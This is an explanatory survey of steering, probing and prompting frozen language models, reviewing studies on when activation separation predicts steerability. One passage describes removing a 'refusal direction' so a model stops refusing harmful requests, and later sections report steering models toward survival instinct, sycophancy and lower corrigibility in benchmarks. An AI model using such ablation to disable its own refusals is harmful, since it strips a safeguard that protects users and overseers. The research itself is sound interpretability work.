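# Limits of controlling language models without training when a concept is poorly represented

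## What does it mean to control a model without training, and to represent a concept poorly?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone who wants to change a finished model's behaviour can train it further, or can leave the weights alone (a frozen model) and work with it at inference time, meaning while it runs, by writing a better prompt, reading the model's internal state, or adding something to that state. These inference-time methods require few resources, and a user can switch them off. But they rely on computations that training has already fixed, and training may never have produced a usable version of the concept the user cares about. How much the methods can do in that case depends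 a good deal on what "poorly represented" means, and the phrase covers several very different conditions.

### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide the design into three parts. An input stage turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of 12 to 96 or more layers then revises those vectors. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network processes each token's vector separately. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", the model needs information about "keys" at the position of "cabinet", and attention moves it there. The third part, the output layer, converts the last vector into a prediction.

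Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the middle part as a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its result. In symbols,

h_new = h_old + layer(h_old).

Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The network's activations are the numbers in the stream and all the other numbers it computes while processing a text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

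The output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, because only that position has access to the whole text. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so an experimenter can add a vector too, and the later layers will process the sum in the same way.

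### Prompting, probing and steering

Prompting changes the model's input text. In-context learning is when the model adapts to instructions or worked examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. It requires no access to the model's internals. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists its drawbacks: results vary with the prompt's phrasing and the order of its examples, and context length limits the method.

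Probing uses a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses sentiment as an example. An experimenter runs positive and negative sentences through the model, collects the activations at some layer, trains the probe to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on sentences it was not trained on. A probe changes nothing by itself, but it becomes a means of control when someone acts on its output, for instance by blocking an answer.

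Steering writes to the activations. The usual recipe takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ and h₋ are activations from the two groups, and n₊ and n₋ count the examples. The result v is a difference-of-means steering vector. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces an activation h with

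h' = h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Details vary. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add the vector at the last token only, at layer 13 in one of their two models, with α between −1.5 and 1.5. Others add it at every token.

A made-up model whose stream holds just two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose two polite sentences give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two blunt ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The polite average is (4, 2), the blunt average is (1, 1), and so v = (3, 1). Steering the blunt activation (1, 0) with α = 1 gives

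(1, 0) + 1 × (3, 1) = (4, 1).

A probe with the rule "polite if the first number exceeds 2" would now classify this activation as polite. The next sentence may still not be polite, because that depends on what the remaining layers do with (4, 1). The second component of v may also represent something other than politeness. If the second number tracks sentence length, and the polite examples were longer, then adding v also pushes the model towards long sentences. With α = 3, the activation becomes (10, 3), which is far from anything the four examples produced.

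Some related techniques do involve training. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that an optimiser tunes and places in front of the text. The vectors need not correspond to real words. Soft prompts have to be trained, but they belong with the inference-time methods because the model's weights don't change. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers by expressing the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update involves nearly 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA update involves 65,536.

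### Concepts as directions

Simple steering, which adds one fixed vector, assumes that the concept being steered corresponds at least roughly to one direction in activation space, and that this direction is the same across texts. The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this assumption. Early support for it came from word vectors, where "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands close to "Paris".

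The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Its counterexamples to the strong version include spirals for numbers in addition problems, concentric shells for token position in an older type of network, and circles for days and months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that two language models use these circles to do calendar arithmetic. A circle takes two dimensions, so a push that moves Monday towards Tuesday does not move Friday towards Saturday.

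Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later revised part of that picture in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at constant speed. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the circle also hardly altered the hour that the model predicted. So the space between Tuesday and Wednesday does not seem to represent Tuesday evening, or anything else they tested, and steering along the circle only lets someone choose among the seven days.

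The weak version has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could refute it, because a counterexample can always count as a feature that the word "some" leaves out. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test data for each claim. That seems right, and people who steer models already have to work roughly this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false, but finds ample evidence that some features behave linearly over a useful range. Ostermann and colleagues consider this approximate linearity enough to justify steering.

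A probe may successfully separate the classes of a concept even when there is no consistent direction along which to manipulate it, a point that *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes for image models.

### Five ways to represent a concept poorly

When a steering vector has no effect, we cannot tell why from that result alone. Tan and colleagues tried 40 datasets of behaviours and found many that they could not steer. They suggested that the datasets might have been too small or too poor, or that the behaviours might lack a linear representation or correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model. We separate five conditions here because they call for different remedies.

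Suppose a company starts to use "bluebird" for a delayed shipment after the model's training has ended. The model does not connect "bluebird" with shipping, so the concept is absent. No probe can read it, and no vector built from the activations can amplify it. A prompt can explain the word, but then the user supplies the concept from parts the model already represents, such as "delayed" and "shipment". In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) claims that no steering method can work if even a small trained network cannot recover the answer from the activations. That follows if the concept really is missing, but a failed probe does not prove that it is, since a probe trained on another layer or on more data might have found it.

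Sarcasm and dry politeness are a more likely case of weak separation. The model computes something relevant, but the activations for the two overlap. Separation statistics measure this by comparing the distance between two groups with the scatter within them. Some overlap is unavoidable because many neurons share the residual stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If three independent concepts share two dimensions, pushing one of them disturbs another.

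*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept has a clean direction, a vector estimated from limited examples can pick up other things that vary with the concept. Cleaner data or a better estimator can remove that contamination. But if a sincere "lovely weather" and a sarcastic one produce the same activations at a given layer, no method can tell them apart there, and every later layer receives the same input in both cases.

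Nonlinear encoding is a more hopeful condition because a better inference-time method can, in principle, overcome it. Suppose a model reads a conversation and stores Anna's opinion in one number and Ben's in another, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the concept is whether they agree. Agreement gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and disagreement gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, even though the product of the two numbers is always 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. No fixed vector works for both kinds of disagreement, because turning (1, −1) into agreement requires adding (0, 2) or (−2, 0), while turning (−1, 1) into agreement requires adding (0, −2) or (2, 0). A method that chooses the vector based on the current activation would work.

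In practice, a concept can seem poorly represented because of how the experimenter frames it. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent when classifying them as "my piece" or "your piece". A black piece is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so working out its colour requires combining two facts, whose piece it is and whose turn it is, just as agreement depends on a combination of two facts.

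A concept can also be easy to read from a model's activations and have no effect on its output. Suppose a model gives hotel reviews one to five stars, and a probe on its activations can tell British from American spelling. If the rating does not depend on spelling, the concept is unused for that purpose. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels. Pushing harder along the spelling direction will leave the rating unchanged or shift it by accident. One can still read the spelling with the probe and then change the rating through the prompt or another direction that affects it. Whether a concept is unused depends on the output, and the same spelling information presumably matters a great deal when the next word is "colour".

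Billa's classification has no separate category for this condition. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations, to classify concepts as unrepresented, present but nonlinearly encoded, or aligned with the output. Billa acknowledges that this test measures only alignment with the output layer, not whether another linear readout would work. A concept may therefore fail the test even if it is encoded along a linear direction that later layers have not yet aligned with the output, or never use.

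Swearing is an everyday example of a suppressed concept, because a chat model learns profanity from its training text and later training discourages it from using any. To a user, this can look as if the model lacks the concept, though it may represent it very well. Inference-time methods are most likely to work on suppressed concepts. Ferrando and colleagues describe the best-known case, the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions and removed that direction from what each component of the model adds to the residual stream, and the model stopped refusing.

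### What frozen weights settle

We can write a model as a function F(x, u; θ), where x is the text, u stands for any injected vectors (a soft prompt, a steering vector or nothing), and θ is the weights. Freezing θ fixes F. Prompting chooses x, and steering and soft prompts choose u, while fine-tuning and LoRA replace F with a different function. A frozen model may still be able to do things training did not teach it, just as a computer can run new programs without any change to its circuitry.

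In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that even a network with a single attention layer and random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class (roughly, those whose output does not jump when the input changes slightly), given the right soft prompt. They choose sample inputs with known answers and build one prompt vector for each. Attention then compares a new input with the samples and averages their answers, giving most weight to the nearest samples, so the answers come from the prompt rather than the network. The result shows that frozen weights alone do not put a behaviour out of reach, but it gives no reason to expect that one steering vector will produce sarcasm in a model that barely represents it.

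Other results show limits to what prompts can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for a given single transformer layer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) showed that if a network is trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, no soft prompt can make it an optimal predictor for a coin that has one of just two biases. The proofs that soft prompts can do nearly anything also mostly rely on specially constructed transformers, a limitation criticised in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), so little follows from them about the pretrained models people use.

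Prompts and injected vectors also differ in the activations and behaviour they can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost surely matches none that a text prompt produces. Part of the reason is that possible prompts are countable, while activation space is continuous. They conclude that no prompt reproduces steered behaviour, but the theorem does not establish this, because two different internal states can still lead to the same sentence. Prompts also do things that a fixed vector does not. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as steering whose strength varies from token to token. Imitating that variation improved on existing steering methods, but ordinary prompting still performed better on a benchmark of complex instructions.

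We therefore have to specify the method when we ask whether a poorly represented concept can be controlled. The first question is whether any input of the permitted kind (ordinary words, one vector at a fixed strength, or a handful of trained vectors) makes a frozen model behave as wanted on new texts without harming its other behaviour. The second is whether someone can find that input with the examples available. Hsu and Lai could compute their prompt directly because they had the network's weights and a supply of correct answers. A user typing into a chat window doesn't have the weights and can't inject a vector.

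## How well does separation in the activations predict whether steering will work?

Building a steering vector is quick, but testing it takes longer because someone has to try several layers and strengths and judge the outputs. A statistic that predicted success from the activations alone would save that work. It might also show whether steering fails because the model represents the concept poorly.

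Interest in a statistic that predicts whether steering will work grew out of results Tan and colleagues published in 2024. For each multiple-choice question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They averaged this difference over the test questions, plotted the average against the steering strength α, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the vector's steerability. If the average difference rises from −1 at α = −1 to 3 at α = 1, the steerability is 2.

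The slopes varied widely between behaviours, and the effect varied between questions about the same behaviour. On several datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on nearly half of the questions. The answer format explained some of this variation. One vector worked better when the desired answer was option B, and another worked better when it was option A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the examples.

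Tan and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7b-Chat with Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, two models that differ in size, design and training data. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset combines a concept with a set of questions, so we can't tell from this whether some concepts are hard to steer or some questions capture them badly.

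### Two measures of separation

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between the two groups' averages with the scatter inside the groups:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here v is the difference-of-means vector and ‖v‖ is its length. Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the numbers in an activation.

The discriminability index, d', ignores everything except position along the steering direction. To compute it, one projects each activation onto the line through the two averages, which gives a single number per example, and then calculates

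d' = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected values and s₊² and s₋² are their variances.

Take an invented concept, formality, in a model whose stream holds two numbers. Four formal sentences give the activations (3, 1), (5, 1), (3, −1) and (5, −1). Four casual ones give (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The averages are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so v = (4, 0), and each number has a variance of 1 within each group. Both measures come to 4:

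SNR = 16 / (2 + 2) = 4 and d' = 4 / √(½(1 + 1)) = 4.

If the second number, which has nothing to do with formality, swings between 3 and −3, its variance rises to 9 while v stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio drops to 16 / (10 + 10) = 0.8, but d' is still 4. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, each with a variance of 1, the ratio would be about 0.002 and d' would still be 4.

This sideways noise matters because nobody knows the true direction. We have to estimate it from examples, and the noise gets into the estimate. With n independent examples in each group, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

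√(n × SNR / (1 + n × SNR)),

where a cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide. With 400 examples per group, it is almost exactly 1 in the noisy two-number model but only about 0.66 in the model with 4,096 numbers. So a concept can have a clean direction and a high d' along it, and still yield a poor steering vector.

Noise can also inflate d' if we compute it on the same examples that produced the vector. Two random samples never have quite the same average, so projecting them onto the line between their averages makes them look separate. In the model with 4,096 numbers per activation, two groups of 400 examples with no real difference between them would get a d' of about 4.5. The inflation should be smaller in practice, since real activations vary along fewer independent directions and paired examples share much of their noise, but it is still a good reason to compute d' on fresh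 examples.

### Correlations across datasets and layers

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the signal-to-noise ratio on 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, 7 on safety and 5 on truthfulness) and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each dataset and layer, they built a vector and computed its separation on half of the examples, then measured the slope on the other half.

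Across all six models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so a straight-line fit would account for about 58 per cent of the variation. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. The average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector predicted steerability almost as well. The number of independent directions along which the pair differences vary was a poor predictor, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39.

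Such a correlation could arise because middle layers have both better separation and stronger effects, whatever the concept, or because a few datasets score high on both at every layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore used regression to remove the average effect of each layer from both quantities and correlated what was left, then did the same for datasets. The ordinary correlation was 0.74 in both cases. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was between 0.62 and 0.79 in the individual models before any controls. Pooled over the models, it was 0.72 with layers controlled and 0.56 with datasets controlled, though the latter figure was only 0.43 in Qwen 3 14B. The ratio seems to predict which datasets will steer well at a given layer better than it ranks the layers for a given dataset.

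The way Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability probably accounts for part of the correlation. The strength α multiplies v, so at α = 1 a vector twice as long shifts the activations twice as far, and a longer v also raises the ratio. Length doesn't explain the whole correlation, because on the persona datasets the full ratio predicted steerability better than ‖v‖² alone in five of the six models. But some of the vectors with low slopes may just be short, and a larger α might be enough to make them work.

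To find out what the ratio measures, they also simulated activations with a known concept direction. Each activation was a sum of the concept direction and 20 to 120 background directions drawn at random from a much larger collection. The concept's coefficient was slightly higher on average in the positive group. Across 6,000 runs, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active background directions and −0.01 with the greatest overlap between any two directions.

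So crowding does not necessarily make a steering vector ineffective, as long as the average of the examples still points in the right direction. The 0.91 is not very surprising, because the simulations always used 400 pairs, and the cosine formula above already implies that the two quantities rise together when the number of examples is fixed. The simulated activations also did not feed into any later layers, so the simulations could not test whether steering changes a model's behaviour.

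Every simulated concept also had a single direction, but real concepts may not. In the earlier example of Anna's and Ben's opinions, the two group averages coincide, so the ratio for "they agree" is zero even if the model computes agreement reliably. In the model that rates hotels, British spelling could have a very high ratio, but pushing the activations along the spelling direction would still not change the star rating.

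### Inputs that move the wrong way

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines individual inputs as well as averages. It expands on a short paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both use 36 multiple-choice datasets and one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it.

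On the most steerable datasets, the projected activations formed two tight clusters with a clear gap between them, while on the least steerable the two groups spread out and overlapped. Across the 36 datasets, d' had a statistically significant rank correlation with the steerability ranking, the average effect, and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. The last correlation is the most convincing because that share depends much less on the vector's length, since doubling the length makes the effect larger but usually doesn't reverse it.

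About a third of all test inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Overlap doesn't directly explain this, because adding v moves every activation the same distance along the line whether or not the groups overlap. Since some answers still shift the wrong way, the later layers' response must depend on the rest of the activation. Braun interprets overlap as a sign of this, because where the groups overlap, an activation's position on the line less consistently predicts how the model will process it.

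The steering vector is the average of the differences between paired positive and negative activations. These differences also cancelled out more on the least steerable datasets, because they pointed in more varied directions. A typical difference there was more than four times as long as the steering vector, compared with about twice as long on the most steerable datasets.

If agreement between the differences causes good steering, raising it should help. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that asked for the behaviour. These additions made the differences agree more, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Depending on the kind, between 29 and 43 per cent of inputs moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data is unlikely to fix it. However,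 Braun acknowledges that testing all the vectors on the same question format may have favoured those that came from similar prompts.

Braun also used two standard classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, to look for directions that separate the groups better than the difference of means does. Along the directions they found, the groups hardly overlapped, even in the least steerable datasets. But Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and then plotted the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only a test on new activations could show that the model represents these behaviours well and that the difference of means misses them.

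### A study that found no relationship

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, came to the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and personas such as pirates, vegans and Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the model's free-text answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance does not explain the difference from 0.76.

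The studies differ in almost everything else, however:

| Study | Measure of separation | Behaviours and models | Outcome | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Signal-to-noise ratio | 38 datasets, six models | Slope of the preference between two answers | Correlation of 0.76 |
| Braun | d' | 36 datasets, one model | Slope, average shift and share of wrong-way inputs, multiple choice | Significant rank correlations |
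| Bas and Novak | Difference between groups, not divided by spread | 50 behaviours, one model | Judged trait score in free text | Correlation of −0.045 |

Which concept looks better separated depends heavily on how separation is measured. A gap of 8 between two groups with a standard deviation of 8 gives a d' of 1, while a gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a d' of 4. Bas and Novak's measure, which uses the raw difference, would rank the first concept higher. They noticed that this difference shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved, which suggests that part of it was noise. They also describe the measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the examples' trait scores, which would not measure separation in the activations.

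Bas and Novak also report an absolute score, whereas the other studies measure change. A chat model that is already agreeable will score high on agreeableness even if the steering vector has no effect. Personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering, but a simple prompt reached 87.9, so much of that score may have little to do with the vector.

Some of their behaviours also require more than a shift in one direction. Steering towards public figures scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting the same model. Answers in the style of Marie Curie might be easy to tell from ordinary answers in the activations, but a good imitation needs facts about her life and work, which one fixed vector may not bring out. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to prefer one of two options given in the prompt.

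The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Bas and Novak give a good reason not to use raw distance to predict how well a model will act out a trait. They did not compute the signal-to-noise ratio or d', so their result does not weaken the evidence for those measures on multiple-choice questions. It does show that this evidence is of little help in ranking 50 varied behaviours in free text.

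### From multiple choice to free text

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by testing whether d' can pick the layer at which to steer. The study covered five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with 110 combinations of layer and strength (22 layers and five strengths) for each behaviour and model. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d' achieved a median of 83 per cent of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d' raised this to 97 per cent.

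For free text, Hundia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the behaviour and excluded settings that often produced garbled answers. The layer with the highest d' achieved a median of 89 per cent of the possible improvement when they averaged activations over the whole response, but 33 per cent when they used only the response's last token. So d' can still help choose a layer when the outcome is judged text. But choosing a layer for one behaviour is easier than predicting which behaviours can be steered, and each free-text test used only 32 prompts.

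Their multiple-choice results allow a rough comparison between behaviours. The maximum d' was roughly 5 to 10 for short-sighted choices, corrigibility (accepting correction) and hallucination, and 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering at the best layer raised accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points for the first three behaviours and 20 points for the other two. This fits Braun's pattern, though five behaviours is a very small sample.

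Survival instinct then proved highly steerable in free text. Hundia and colleagues built another set of vectors from the last token before the response, using system prompts that asked for the behaviour or its opposite. At the best layer, these vectors raised the judged score, on a 0-to-1 scale, from 0.07 to 1.00 in Gemma, from 0.21 to 0.99 in Llama and from 0.41 to 0.99 in Qwen. Vectors from averaged responses raised Qwen's score only from 0.39 to 0.45.

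The same frozen model looked almost unsteerable with one method and fully steerable with another. This counts against treating a low d' as evidence that a model represents a concept poorly, and it seems to conflict with Braun's view that better training data won't help. The two results are compatible if Braun's behaviours are hard to steer mainly on multiple-choice questions, but nobody has run both tests on the same models.

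Hundia and colleagues also tried to use position along the steering line to tell whether steering had worked on individual inputs. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In multiple choice, the three behaviours with high d' scored between 0.92 and 1.00, and the other two between −0.07 and 0.30. In free text, results varied too much between behaviours, models and recipes for the method to be reliable.

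Another approach is to steer the model and observe its response. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts in three small models. They trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether an answer would miss the concept, express it coherently or become incoherent. For difference-of-means vectors, it scored about 0.72 on concepts that were not in its training data, where 1 would be perfect. The most useful information was the direction in which the activations had moved relative to the steering vector, which cannot be calculated from unsteered examples.

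Their data also show that steering success is a poor guide to what a model represents. With difference-of-means vectors, surface features such as emojis and capital letters had success rates of 9 to 12 per cent across all steering strengths, compared with 21 to 30 per cent for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question. Yet these models are unlikely to represent capital letters worse than clarifying questions.

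Whether steering works depends on how later layers respond to a direction, as well as how cleanly that direction separates the examples. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions along which a change has a large effect on later computation. This lowered median accuracy at detecting 50 concepts from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but improved steering by a median of 17 per cent in Llama and 118 per cent in Gemma. Billa predicted steering from how well activations line up with the model's output, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in controlled tasks.

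## Why can a probe find a concept that steering cannot move?

A probe can use any pattern in the activations that correlates with the concept, even one the model never uses, but steering works only if later layers respond to the direction we push in. In the hotel-rating model, a probe can detect British spelling, but later layers don't respond when we push along its direction.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features that a probe reads overlap with those that affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and studied an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features out of 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely each one aligns with the probe, and again by how strongly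 a small change in it would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, although it moved the probe's reading about five times as far. Removing random features changed 1 per cent. The gap narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. So the model makes some use of what the probe reads, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features affect the answers.

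A probe can also be a poor guide to which layer to steer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but steering along the same direction had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe narrowed the search to the correct half of the network but did not identify the layer where steering worked best.

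A concept that steering fails to move in one test might still be steerable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a linear readout that recovered the truth perfectly, although small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect. But the unsteered model never answered truthfully in that test, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. The pushes were also at most 8.6 per cent of the activations' typical length, and a stronger push might have worked.

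### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough capacity and examples it can learn a task that the network being probed has not solved.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

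A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on tagging parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which uses meaningless labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it learned the meaningless labels nearly as well as the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, hardly raised selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

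Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for giving "love" the same label everywhere, when the real task requires telling the noun from the verb. The best possible control probe is therefore a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially on a network with random weights, so control accuracy depends partly on the activations and not just on the probe's capacity to memorise. Low selectivity means that we can't tell where a probe's accuracy came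 from, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

A control works best when it is designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate state would lead to success. A probe could have scored well by detecting only the state's position in the text, since states at some positions lead to success more often than others. The paper's controls therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

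The opposite mistake is to conclude that a concept is absent because a linear probe fails to find it. In the earlier example, a linear probe would do no better than chance at detecting whether Anna and Ben agree. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case when they trained probes to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, the best probe with hidden layers was 92.8 per cent accurate and the simpler probe was 91 per cent accurate. They concluded that the simpler probe cannot access some of ELMo's information about syntax.

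### Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa tried to avoid the problems of trained probes by using the model's own output layer, which needs no further training. The Linear Accessibility Profile starts from a family of prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", which should continue with "France". At each layer, Billa applies the logit lens and checks whether the correct answer gets the highest score of any token. The share of prompts that pass is the layer's logit-lens accuracy. Guessing would score almost zero, because the vocabulary of the main test model, Gemma-2-2B, has about 256,000 tokens.

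The next step is a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer that adds a correction to the activation before it goes through the same frozen output layer. Billa trained the correction on 80 per cent of the prompts. The gap in accuracy between this probe and the logit lens is meant to measure information that the layer contains but the output layer can't yet decode. The profile also includes how much small random changes to the activation at that layer disturb the output.

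To test steering, Billa picks one answer, such as "Spanish", and builds a difference-of-means vector between the prompts with that answer and all other prompts. Adding this vector to the other prompts should make "Spanish" more likely, and the steering effect is the rise in its probability.

On five broad families in Gemma-2-2B, the best accuracy at any layer was:

| Family | Model's own answers | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe |
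|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences (days, months, letters) | 78% | 71% | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 69% | 90% |
| Word changes (opposites, plurals, past tenses) | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| Analogies | 72% | 45% | 63% |
| Geography | 60% | 28% | 100% |

The logit lens scored zero on all five up to layer 15 of 26 and then improved quickly. Within each family, steering worked best at roughly the same layers as the lens, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Both improve with depth, and the pooled correlation controlling for depth was 0.51.

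Comparing the broad families revealed little, because they differ in format and in the number of possible answers. Billa therefore built 25 controlled families with matching templates, each with two possible answers (Europe or Asia, metal or wood, hot or cold) and about 22 items per answer. Up to 24 of these families could be tested with steering in any one model. Across five models, the rank correlation between a family's best logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma, logit-lens accuracy was 41 per cent on continents, and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. Both figures were zero for "natural" against "artificial".

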